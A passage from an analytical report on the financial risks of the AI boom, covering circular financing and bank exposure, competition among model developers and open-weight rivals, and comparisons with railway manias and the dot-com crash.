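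The soundness of these deals depends on how much the buyer earns outside them. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic earns enough to cover its adjusted costs, so its suppliers' stakes look like ordinary investments in a fast-growing buyer. The trade publication Capacity takes a middle view, that circular financing "is not inherently unsound" but concentrates risk where it is hard to detect with ordinary credit analysis. A neocloud's sales, its loans and its supplier's investment may all depend on the same few companies, so a lender who sees a long contract, a rich backer and a growing order book may wrongly count them as three separate reasons for confidence.

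### Banks, funds and the wider economy

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and their vehicles, private credit funds and utilities, according to Lichtenberg's account of the Federal Reserve's report. If 5% of that defaulted and lenders recovered half, the banks would lose $25 billion, roughly two months of profits for the six biggest. If 20% defaulted and lenders recovered only 20%, as telecom bondholders did, the loss would be $160 billion, about a year of those six banks' profits. A loss that large would surely cut lending, but it would require trouble to spread well beyond start-ups.

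High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds would probably take losses first, because they hold the riskier slices of data-centre debt. Some private lending funds make loans that run for years but let investors withdraw every quarter. In 2026, Blue Owl, Apollo, Blackstone and other managers limited withdrawals, The New Arab reported. The IMF's Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that in a crisis, borrowers could draw on credit that lending funds have promised on demand while investors try to withdraw, and sound companies would then find it harder to borrow.

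Vamvakidis and Wu also report that, in the IMF's test of a bad downturn, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below the capital regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The test is not specific to AI. These banks are also lending more to funds outside the banking system, so losses at those funds can hurt them. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in June that a sharp fall in AI prices could set off "a more widespread credit crunch", according to Fortune (2026).

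European officials are calmer about what has happened so far. According to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), banks are not heavily exposed to AI directly, though losses could reach them through funds. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote to members of the European Parliament that heavy bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs but had not significantly affected those of governments. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" but describes spillovers between markets as limited. By the time it came out on 26 November, the Nasdaq 100 had twice been down by a fifth in a week, so the financial system had already withstood a modest test.

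The wider economy would suffer even if no lender failed. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, says the boom supports spending in two ways, because companies build data centres and shareholders spend more when share prices rise. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published on 9 November 2026, Jason Furman estimates that data-centre building has so far raised US output by about 0.3%, a small gain for such a large boom because most of the money goes on imported equipment. He estimates that higher share prices bring the total gain to about 0.6%. Losing all of it would be painful but far less severe than the 4% fall in output of 2007–09, and countries that export chips and servers, such as Taiwan and South Korea, would bear much of the cut in investment.

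A crash could take away more than the boom has added. Economists often assume that households spend 2 or 3 cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose for good. The autumn sell-off had wiped out $8.5 trillion at its low point. A permanent loss of that size would cut spending by $170–255 billion a year, or 0.5–0.8% of US output, though the cut would be smaller to the extent that foreigners own the shares. Governments also have less room to help than after the dot-com crash. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% in 2001, but in late November 2026 traders expected it to raise rates because of inflation.

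### What would settle it

The best test of the circular deals would be a year in which suppliers stopped funding their customers. If orders held up, the final demand was real and the suppliers' money had only sped it up. If orders fell by close to the amount the suppliers had withdrawn, Burry's comparison with the telecom boom would look much more convincing. As new data centres open in 2027 and 2028, more of the leases will also appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets, where investors can compare them with profits.

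Barr worries that, with opaque financing, "it is hard to know where risk resides". The figures for guarantees do little to help, because they rarely show who has guaranteed whom. The failure of one large neocloud would reveal more about where the risk lies than another stress test. While computing is scarce, its lenders might recover most of their money by renting the machines to someone else, as CoreWeave's experience with used chips suggests. In a glut, lenders would all be looking for customers at once, as the owners of dark fibre were in 2002.

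## Will today's AI leaders be the ones that profit?

Even if AI brings in enough to repay its lenders, today's leading companies may not be the ones that profit. MySpace once led social networking, but Facebook made most of the money. The blogger John Gruber, whom Willison (2024) quotes, compared OpenAI with Netscape. He argued that investors in 1995 were right about the web but wrong to think Netscape was a good way to invest in it.

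Earlier platforms kept their users through network effects, switching costs, scale or control of distribution. Model developers have some of these protections but lack the strongest one.

### Network effects

Facebook became more useful to people as their friends joined. Developers wrote programs for Windows because it had the users, and those programs brought in more users. Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, sees no similar network effect in AI. A ChatGPT user gains nothing when a friend joins, and when a developer builds a product on an AI model, the people who use the product don't know or care which model it runs on.

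That could change if models learned continuously from their users, because the developer with the most users might then have the best model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training on user feedback could help developers who keep their models private pull ahead of those who publish them. But many ChatGPT users produce little data for such training. By Evans's figures, four in five sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day.

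### Switching costs

A company that changes models has to rebuild its connections to files and programs, its access rules and its tests. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, counts the need for this work among the main defences of the American developers.

Switching costs protect a supplier's small accounts better than its large ones. If a rival does the same work for 30% less and moving costs $100,000, a customer that spends $50,000 a year saves $15,000 a year and needs almost seven years to recover the cost. A customer that spends $10 million a year saves $3 million, so it would break even in four months even if its move cost $1 million. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all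 its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Customer contracts add little protection. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than the company sells in a quarter and a tiny fraction of what it has promised its suppliers.

Market shares have moved quickly. The table shows estimates by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures of how businesses divide their spending on APIs, which let a company's own software use a model. The latest figures come from the firm's *2026* (2026) and the 2023 figures from its earlier research.

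| Developer | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |

Google tripled its share in two years and lost more than half of it in the next. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its estimates need some outside support. Data from the payments company Ramp, which sees what its American business customers pay for, also put Anthropic ahead, though by much less. In October 2026, 44.8% of those customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had 6.3%, up from 4.1% a month earlier.

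Ramp's figures also show how many customers use both leaders. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI at all, so at least

44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6%

paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is half of those that paid for AI. Individuals do the same. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82% of 170 active users had more than one assistant, although its sample was unusually keen on technology. A customer who already pays two suppliers can move work between them in an afternoon.

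Some customers are less likely to switch. *State of AI* (2026), a study of requests sent through the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes a "glass slipper" effect, in which users tend to stay with a model that meets their needs early. Companies that build their AI agents with a developer's own tools should also find it harder to leave, and OpenAI has the advantage here. Marshall (2026) reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that 69% of the 75 companies using OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main platform, compared with 38% of the 45 using Anthropic's. The samples are small, but they suggest that Anthropic's larger sales depend more than OpenAI's do on having the preferred model.

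### Scale and open-weight rivals

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a developer with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. Evans compares AI with chip manufacturing, where the price of a leading factory doubled about every four years until only a few companies could afford one. He is less sure that the survivors will earn much. Some of them, such as Google, could sell access to models at cost because they make their money elsewhere.

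The main threat to this advantage comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long these models took to match the scores of the best closed ones. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. Both estimates may understate the lag, because *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

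A developer with a lead of a few months can charge extra for a new ability only during those months, and then has to pay to develop another. Prices have fallen accordingly. Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average price per token on its marketplace fell 84% between early January and late November, partly because customers moved to cheaper models. They bought 52 times as many tokens and spent 8.4 times as much.

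Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier. Proprietary models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending, so their tokens cost roughly ten times as much on average. Large companies, which mostly buy directly from developers, use open models less. Menlo found that open models' share of business usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%.

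Customers have a sound reason to pay more. Menlo's average prices, which 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, were $0.70 per million tokens for private models and $0.13 for open ones. Suppose a task takes two million tokens and each failure costs $20 of an employee's time. If the private model succeeds 90% of the time and the open one 80%, the full cost per task is

private: $1.40 + 0.1 × $20 = $3.40
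open: $0.26 + 0.2 × $20 = $4.26

The private model is cheaper although its tokens cost five times as much. If the open model improves to 88%, its cost falls to $2.66 and the customer should switch. Private developers therefore keep the revenue only where their models are clearly better, which for now means the longest and hardest tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that either kind of model can do work that would take a person less than eight hours.

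### Chips, data and copying

Moonshot, which makes Kimi, reached the frontier with far less money than its American rivals. In July 2026 it was reportedly seeking to list at a valuation of about $30 billion, on annualised revenue of about $300 million. But Taboga reports that after releasing Kimi K3 that month, Moonshot temporarily had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. At least while chips and electricity are scarce, access to them protects the leaders better than technical knowledge does.

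Stored user data may protect them too, unless rivals can copy what a model has learned by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied the accusation.

Taboga gives a reason to think that copying works badly for long tasks. If a copy has a chance ε of departing from the original at each step, the chance that it departs at least once in T steps is

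1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

A copy with a 0.1% chance of error at each step has about a 10% chance of making at least one error over 100 steps and a 63% chance over 1,000. If it was trained only on the original's successful steps, it has not learned how to recover from its own mistakes. This argument is plausible, but he calls the question open, and the short lags that Raschka and Epoch measured suggest rivals catch up somehow.

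### Distribution and brand

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, far more than any of the early social networks had. The brand is OpenAI's best asset, but only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid when Evans wrote. He thinks early leads fade when products look alike, and competition shifts to brand and distribution. Google can put its Gemini assistant into its search engine, browser and Android phones, and the Gemini app now has more than a billion monthly users.

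Distribution has worked much less well with businesses. Google sells its models to companies that already rent its computers, yet its share of API spending fell from 21% to 9%. Unlike most consumers, who use whatever is in front of them, developers compare models before choosing one.

### Which layer keeps the profits

Menlo estimates that the three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, receive 69% of what businesses spend on using AI, up from 50% a year earlier. But Anthropic spent more than half of its third-quarter revenue on computing, and both it and OpenAI made operating losses in the quarter, while the cloud divisions of Amazon and Google made large profits.

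Cloud companies have the strongest position of the three groups because they can rent out their machines whichever model wins, including an open one. The market's reaction to Kimi K3 fits this. Over the two trading days after 15 July, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese companies that do little except develop models, fell 35% and 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large other businesses, lost about 1%. Other news moved prices that week too, so this is only suggestive. Cloud capacity is also expensive to build, and these companies could win the customers and still earn a poor return if everyone builds too much of it.

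Application makers can choose between models, which gives them some power over their suppliers. Sacra reports that the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product. But model developers can enter any market that looks profitable. In coding, the largest one, annual sales of the developers' own tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Other companies' sales grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion, but their share of the market fell from about 77% to 29%. Established software companies have kept a larger share where they already manage the customer's records. They receive 91% of AI spending on IT and 68% on personnel departments.

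Taboga expects open models to shift profits between these groups rather than eliminate those profits. Free software did the same in the 1990s, when it hurt companies that sold the software it replaced but helped those that sold hosting, support and databases alongside it.

### One company or all of them

A high valuation means something different to an investor who owns one developer than to one who owns the whole industry. Suppose four developers are worth 100 each and the cloud companies are worth 400 together. The table uses invented numbers to show what an investment of 100 would become in four cases.

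| Outcome | In one developer | Spread over four developers | Spread over everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer wins and is worth 400 | 400 or 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Developers fall to 25 each, cloud companies rise to 700 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| A newcomer wins, developers fall to 25 each | 25 | 25 | 63 |
| Competition passes the gains to customers, cloud companies fall to 200 | 25 | 25 | 38 |

In the first case, three out of four investors who bought shares in only one developer lost everything, even though every price was fair. Owning shares in all the developers removes that risk, but not the risk that model development is a poor business. Also owning shares in the cloud companies protects against the second case. Investors cannot protect themselves against the third, because the winner may not exist yet.

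The developers' valuations also have to be achievable at the same time. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. The company was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day of public trading (Bhuiyan, 2026). If that valuation and OpenAI's $852 billion require revenue in the same proportion, the two companies will need combined revenue of roughly $770 billion to $1 trillion a year by 2030. Businesses now spend about $177 billion a year on using AI from all suppliers. Consumers and advertisers would supply some of the difference, and business spending grew more than fivefold in the past year. But Kharazian found that spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October.

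### What to watch in 2027

Profit margins will be better evidence than market shares of whether today's AI leaders will profit. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic would be worth 70–81% less if its gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of serving customers, stayed below 35%. After paying for all its computing, including training, Anthropic kept 52 cents of each dollar of sales in the second quarter and 42 cents in the third. If that figure recovers once the company stops renting expensive short-notice capacity, while open models remain only three or four months behind, customers are paying for something that rivals cannot easily copy.

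OpenAI's stalled sales are a useful test of how much its brand matters. If they pick up only when a better model arrives, customers are choosing on quality and will leave when a competitor's model is better. Open models received 4% of business spending in September. If that share rose to 15 or 20% while open models remained as far behind closed ones, it would mean that many customers had decided slightly older abilities were good enough. A lead of a few months would then not be worth a trillion dollars.

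## How far one boom can predict another

Michael Burry bases his forecast for AI on Cisco, Jeremy Grantham on the railways, and Jeff Bezos on fibre and biotech drugs, and each predicts the outcome his example suggests. The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, chose the American railway boom of the 1870s, the last time private investment in a new technology ran at 2–3% of the economy. That boom ended in the longest slump in American history, according to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*. These cases are all real, so the dispute is over which ones are good guides to the AI boom.

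### Booms that nobody calls manias

Most booms in the history books are there because they crashed. In *Bubble Investing* (2015), William Goetzmann avoided this bias by counting every boom in about forty national stock markets since 1900, including markets that wars and revolutions later closed. He found 460 cases in which prices doubled within three years. Five years later, the market had lost at least half its value in about 10% of those cases, compared with 6% of all five-year periods.

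Other researchers started from different lists and got very different answers.

| Source | Cases | What counts as a bad end | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goetzmann | National markets that doubled in three years | Value down by half five years later | 10% |
| Greenwood and co-authors | US industries that doubled in two years and far outran the market | A fall of 40% within two years | 21 of 40 |
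| A 2018 study cited by The Economist | Innovations from 1825 to 2000 | A bubble | 37 of 51 |
| Grantham | Prices far above their long-term trend | A return to the trend | All but a few of more than 300 |

These results are compatible because a whole market is steadier than one industry, and a 40% fall at some point within two years is more common than a halving measured after five years. AI fits none of the rows neatly, because it is one industry that makes up a third or more of the American market.

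Even two centuries of data contain too few booms to give reliable odds. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, found 65 months in 232 years when American share prices had doubled over the previous three years. Within five years, prices had doubled again after 7 of those months and had lost the whole gain after 10. Neighbouring months belong to the same boom, so these 17 outcomes may come from only one or two episodes. They warn that odds based on so few cases "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence".

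### Britain's two railway manias

Britain had two railway manias within about ten years, one in the 1830s and a better-known one in the 1840s. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) searched the standard books for the 1830s mania and found that most ignored or misdescribed it. Kindleberger's list of ten great bubbles includes the Dutch tulip mania but no British railway mania.

In 1835–36 investors committed more than 8% of Britain's annual output to railways. They paid a small deposit on each share and owed the rest in instalments as construction went on. Share prices collapsed, most lines cost about twice their estimates, and shareholders kept paying through years of financial panic and depression. An investor in the London and South Western Railway had paid £10 by June 1835 for a holding worth £5.50. By the end of 1843 that investor, after buying every new share on offer, had paid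 £95.50 for shares worth £172.

That line did better than most, but established railways as a group paid dividends of 4.3% on invested capital in early 1843, when government bonds paid about 3%. In 1836 the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill had written that it was absurd to expect both this line and the Great Western to pay, but by 1843 both were paying very well. Mill's doubts were reasonable, and the promoters were right partly by luck. They expected people to travel between the big cities at each end, but much of the traffic came from stations in between.

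Railway investors in the 1840s took the success of the 1830s as their precedent. Parliament authorised 91 miles of new railway in 1843 and 4,538 miles in 1846. Railway construction took 5.7% of national output in 1846, 6.7% in 1847 and 4.7% in 1848 (Campbell and Turner, 2015, *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*). The four largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2026, including what they spend abroad, is a little over 2% of American output.

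Railway shares lost about 65% between 1845 and 1850, and dividends fell from 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% in 1850. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, puts most of the blame on higher costs and lower traffic than promised, though the public blamed fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King". Promoters promised that a mile of new line would cost £20,000 and take in £2,000 a year, but a mile typically cost £30,000–40,000 and took in £1,000–1,500. Investors therefore expected £10 of yearly revenue for every £100 they spent and got between £2.50 and £5, before operating costs.

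Campbell and Turner explain why sensible railway managers built so much. In 1843, two thirds of the stretches of line in Britain had no competing route. By 1850, only 18% of those same stretches still had none. The companies most exposed to rivals expanded the most, and the study's simulations suggest that a company that stood still would have faced even more competition. Each company's decision to expand made sense given what the others were doing, but profit per mile fell by about a third. Google is in much the same position if it is spending on AI mainly to protect its search business.

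The network roughly tripled in length, but historians disagree about the value of that legacy. *Democratising Speculation* (Quinn and Turner, 2020) calls the mania "much too wasteful to be considered useful". Quinn told Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that the badly designed network still causes problems. Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the economy gained overall. Both views can be right, since a wasteful network can be much worse than a planned one and still much better than none.

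They also disagree about the harm done at the time. Krugman says the fall in railway spending pushed Britain into a nasty recession, and The Economist reports that unemployment doubled. Quinn thinks the damage was limited because banks had stayed out. Britain also had a banking crisis and a food shortage in 1847, so nobody can say how much of the slump the railways caused.

### Five comparisons, five forecasts

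The next table shows what each earlier boom would predict for AI.

| If AI resembles | What happened to the people who paid | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | Shares fell below what owners had put in, then paid good dividends | Owners who keep building come out ahead |
| British railways, 1840s | Shares lost about 65% and dividends more than halved | Customers come, but too many builders share them |
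| Telecom networks, 1996–2002 | Bondholders recovered just over 20% | Lenders lose as well as shareholders |
| Dot-com websites | Most lost nearly everything, and Amazon took ten years to regain its 1999 price | A few survivors win, and few investors pick them early |
| Virtual worlds, 2021–23 | Meta lost $40 billion and paid for it from advertising | Customers stay away, and rich companies absorb the loss |

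AI already has paying customers, so the last case is the least likely guide. Choosing between the others is harder. The railways of the 1840s and the telecom networks failed in a similar way, with demand growing fast but supply growing faster. Railway passenger numbers rose 180% in the 1840s, but receipts from passengers rose only 109%, while mileage rose 205%.

A recent and closely related precedent misled railway investors in 1845. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that reliable demand figures could have shown them that the new lines would not pay. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a comparison of cloud sales with the cost of the chips. History is useful here mainly for identifying which figures mattered.

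### The two booms side by side

| | Internet and telecom, 1995–2002 | AI, 2022–2026 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spends | Many new telecom companies and websites | Mostly four very large companies | Today's main builders have other income |
| Source of funds | Debt for networks, share sales for websites | Mostly their own cash until 2025, now more debt | This advantage is shrinking |
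| Profits of the leaders | Cisco earned good profits but sold for 200 times earnings; most websites lost money | Nvidia sells for about 18 times earnings; OpenAI loses money | Nvidia needs less growth, but its profits depend on the boom |
| Speed of adoption | Traffic doubled about once a year | ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users within four years | Customers arrived sooner, though many pay nothing |
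| Life of the assets | Decades for fibre | Roughly three to six years for chips | AI has less time to earn its money back |
| Limits on supply | Few, and most fibre lay unused | Chips, electricity and finished buildings are scarce | Shortage delays a glut but also encourages building |
| Interest rates | Rose until May 2000, then fell sharply | Markets expect a rise in December 2026 | A central bank fighting inflation has less room to help |

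Nobody can add up these rows into a verdict, because they depend on each other. The shortage of chips, for example, supports Nvidia's profits.

Comparisons between booms can also go out of date quickly. In 2025 The Economist rated ten historical bubbles on factors such as who paid and how long the assets lasted, and judged that AI would rank behind only the three giant railway busts of the 19th century. It was partly reassured that the big technology firms had borrowed little and made up only 2% of the investment-grade bond market. Those firms have since borrowed heavily, so a comparison that was fair in 2025 understated the risk a year later.

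### The falls of 2000 and 2026

In his Wall Street Journal column of 22 November 2026, *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, James Mackintosh (2026) compared how far seven technology shares had fallen from their highs in 2000 and in 2026.

| Company | Fall from high to end of 2000 | Fall from 2026 high |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
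| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall was almost the same, at 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026, but the shares that fell most in 2000 were generally not the ones that fell most in 2026. The list also leaves out every company that did not survive, such as Global Crossing and WorldCom. Some of the survivors have changed a great deal, including Nvidia, which was a small maker of graphics chips in 2000 and was at the centre of the boom in 2026.

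The fall in Nvidia's shares in 2000 was a poor guide even to their own later performance. They roughly quadrupled in 2001 and then lost more than four fifths of their value in 2002.

One big difference, Mackintosh points out, is that the dot-com crash led to a recession and the AI sell-off had not. This offers limited reassurance, because the American recession did not begin until March 2001, a year after the Nasdaq's peak, and the Nasdaq 100 set its record only in October 2026.

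Prices also did not fall steadily in 2000. By 23 May the Nasdaq Composite had fallen 37% from its March peak. It then rose 35% in eight weeks and fell 42% from there by the end of the year. An investor looking at the chart in July could have thought the crash was over. So the rebound of late November 2026 and the new fall on 4 December are both weak evidence about whether the worst has passed. EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost more than 7% during trading on 4 December.

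The Nasdaq also had large falls before its peak in March 2000. Xu Liang (2026), in *互联网泡沫前，纳指四次大跌都涨回来了*, counts at least four from 1996 onward, each of 13% or more, and the index recovered from all of them. Huxiu's *科网泡沫，最后120天* (2026) describes how prices slipped in January 2000 and then rose about 30% in two months to the final high. A fall of around 20%, like that of November 2026, could therefore be either a pause in a boom or the start of a crash.

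Good business news also does not show whether the AI boom will end as the dot-com boom did. FX168's *AI股崩盘只是开始？* (2026) reports a warning from Dario Perkins, a strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, that investors in early 2000 could also point to strong demand and rising profits. Cisco's over-optimistic forecasts late that year support his point.

Xu thinks the 2000 crash was different because it cut off customers' money for buying equipment. Once internet and telecom companies could no longer sell shares or borrow, they stopped ordering, their suppliers' profits fell, and share prices fell again. Looking for this sequence is a better test than comparing the shapes of charts. By early December 2026 it had not happened on any large scale, and the hyperscalers had not cut back. It would most likely start with OpenAI and the neoclouds, because they depend most on new funding.

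### Does AI have any precedent?

Some investors reject all these comparisons. The Economist quotes Gavin Baker of the asset manager Atreides Management, who said that AI's leaders were "in a race to create a Digital God". A more modest version of the argument is that AI may speed up its own development because, unlike railways, AI systems write software and can help with the research that produces their successors.

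Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth. The generations then take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and the whole endless series fits into

12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months

If anything like this happened, past booms would be of little use for predicting AI's future. The growth formula for share prices would also fail, because it works only when growth stays below the return investors require.

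But AI can only speed up the parts of the work it can do. If 4 of the 12 months are spent waiting for chips, electricity and long experiments, no generation can take less than 4 months, and progress levels off at three times its original pace. Earlier technologies had similar feedback loops. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades. Those loops helped the technologies a great deal but did not protect people who invested at the top of a boom.

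The evidence that AI is unusual is fairly strong. AI has beaten most forecasts of its abilities, according to Todd's scoring. The journalist Derek Thompson, who had thought AI was a bubble, became less sure of that because of AI revenue. The payments firm Stripe reports that AI companies are growing faster than any earlier generation of companies on its platform. These facts show that AI is improving and selling quickly, but not that it is speeding up its own progress, which can't be inferred from sales figures.

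The argument also sets no limit on price, because no one can measure the probability it depends on. Baker spoke of tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars of added value. A 1% chance of $200 trillion is worth $2 trillion, more than Anthropic's valuation at its listing, while a 0.1% chance is worth $200 billion.

In The Ringer's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), Paul Kedrosky says that if this boom were not followed by something like a crash, it would be the first time in economic history. The British railways of the 1830s are a partial exception. Their share prices crashed, as his rule predicts, but investors who kept paying ended up with a good return.

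Odlyzko, who rediscovered that exception, is sceptical of the AI boom. He told Harford that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for, but that with generative AI "we are losing contact with reality". His own research is a reason for caution about that scepticism, because Mill also had good grounds for doubt in 1836.

People who said in the 1830s that railways were different from earlier manias were right, but those who expected the same success in the 1840s were wrong, although the technology was the same and better understood. Every boom differs from earlier ones in some way, so saying "this time is different" proves nothing unless the speaker names the difference and explains which earlier losses it would prevent. If AI sped up its own development, demand might grow fast enough to fill the data centres, and one developer might pull far enough ahead to keep its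 profits. But if several developers sped up together, competition would still pass most of the gains to customers, and chips would become obsolete sooner, which would hurt the lenders who hold them as security.
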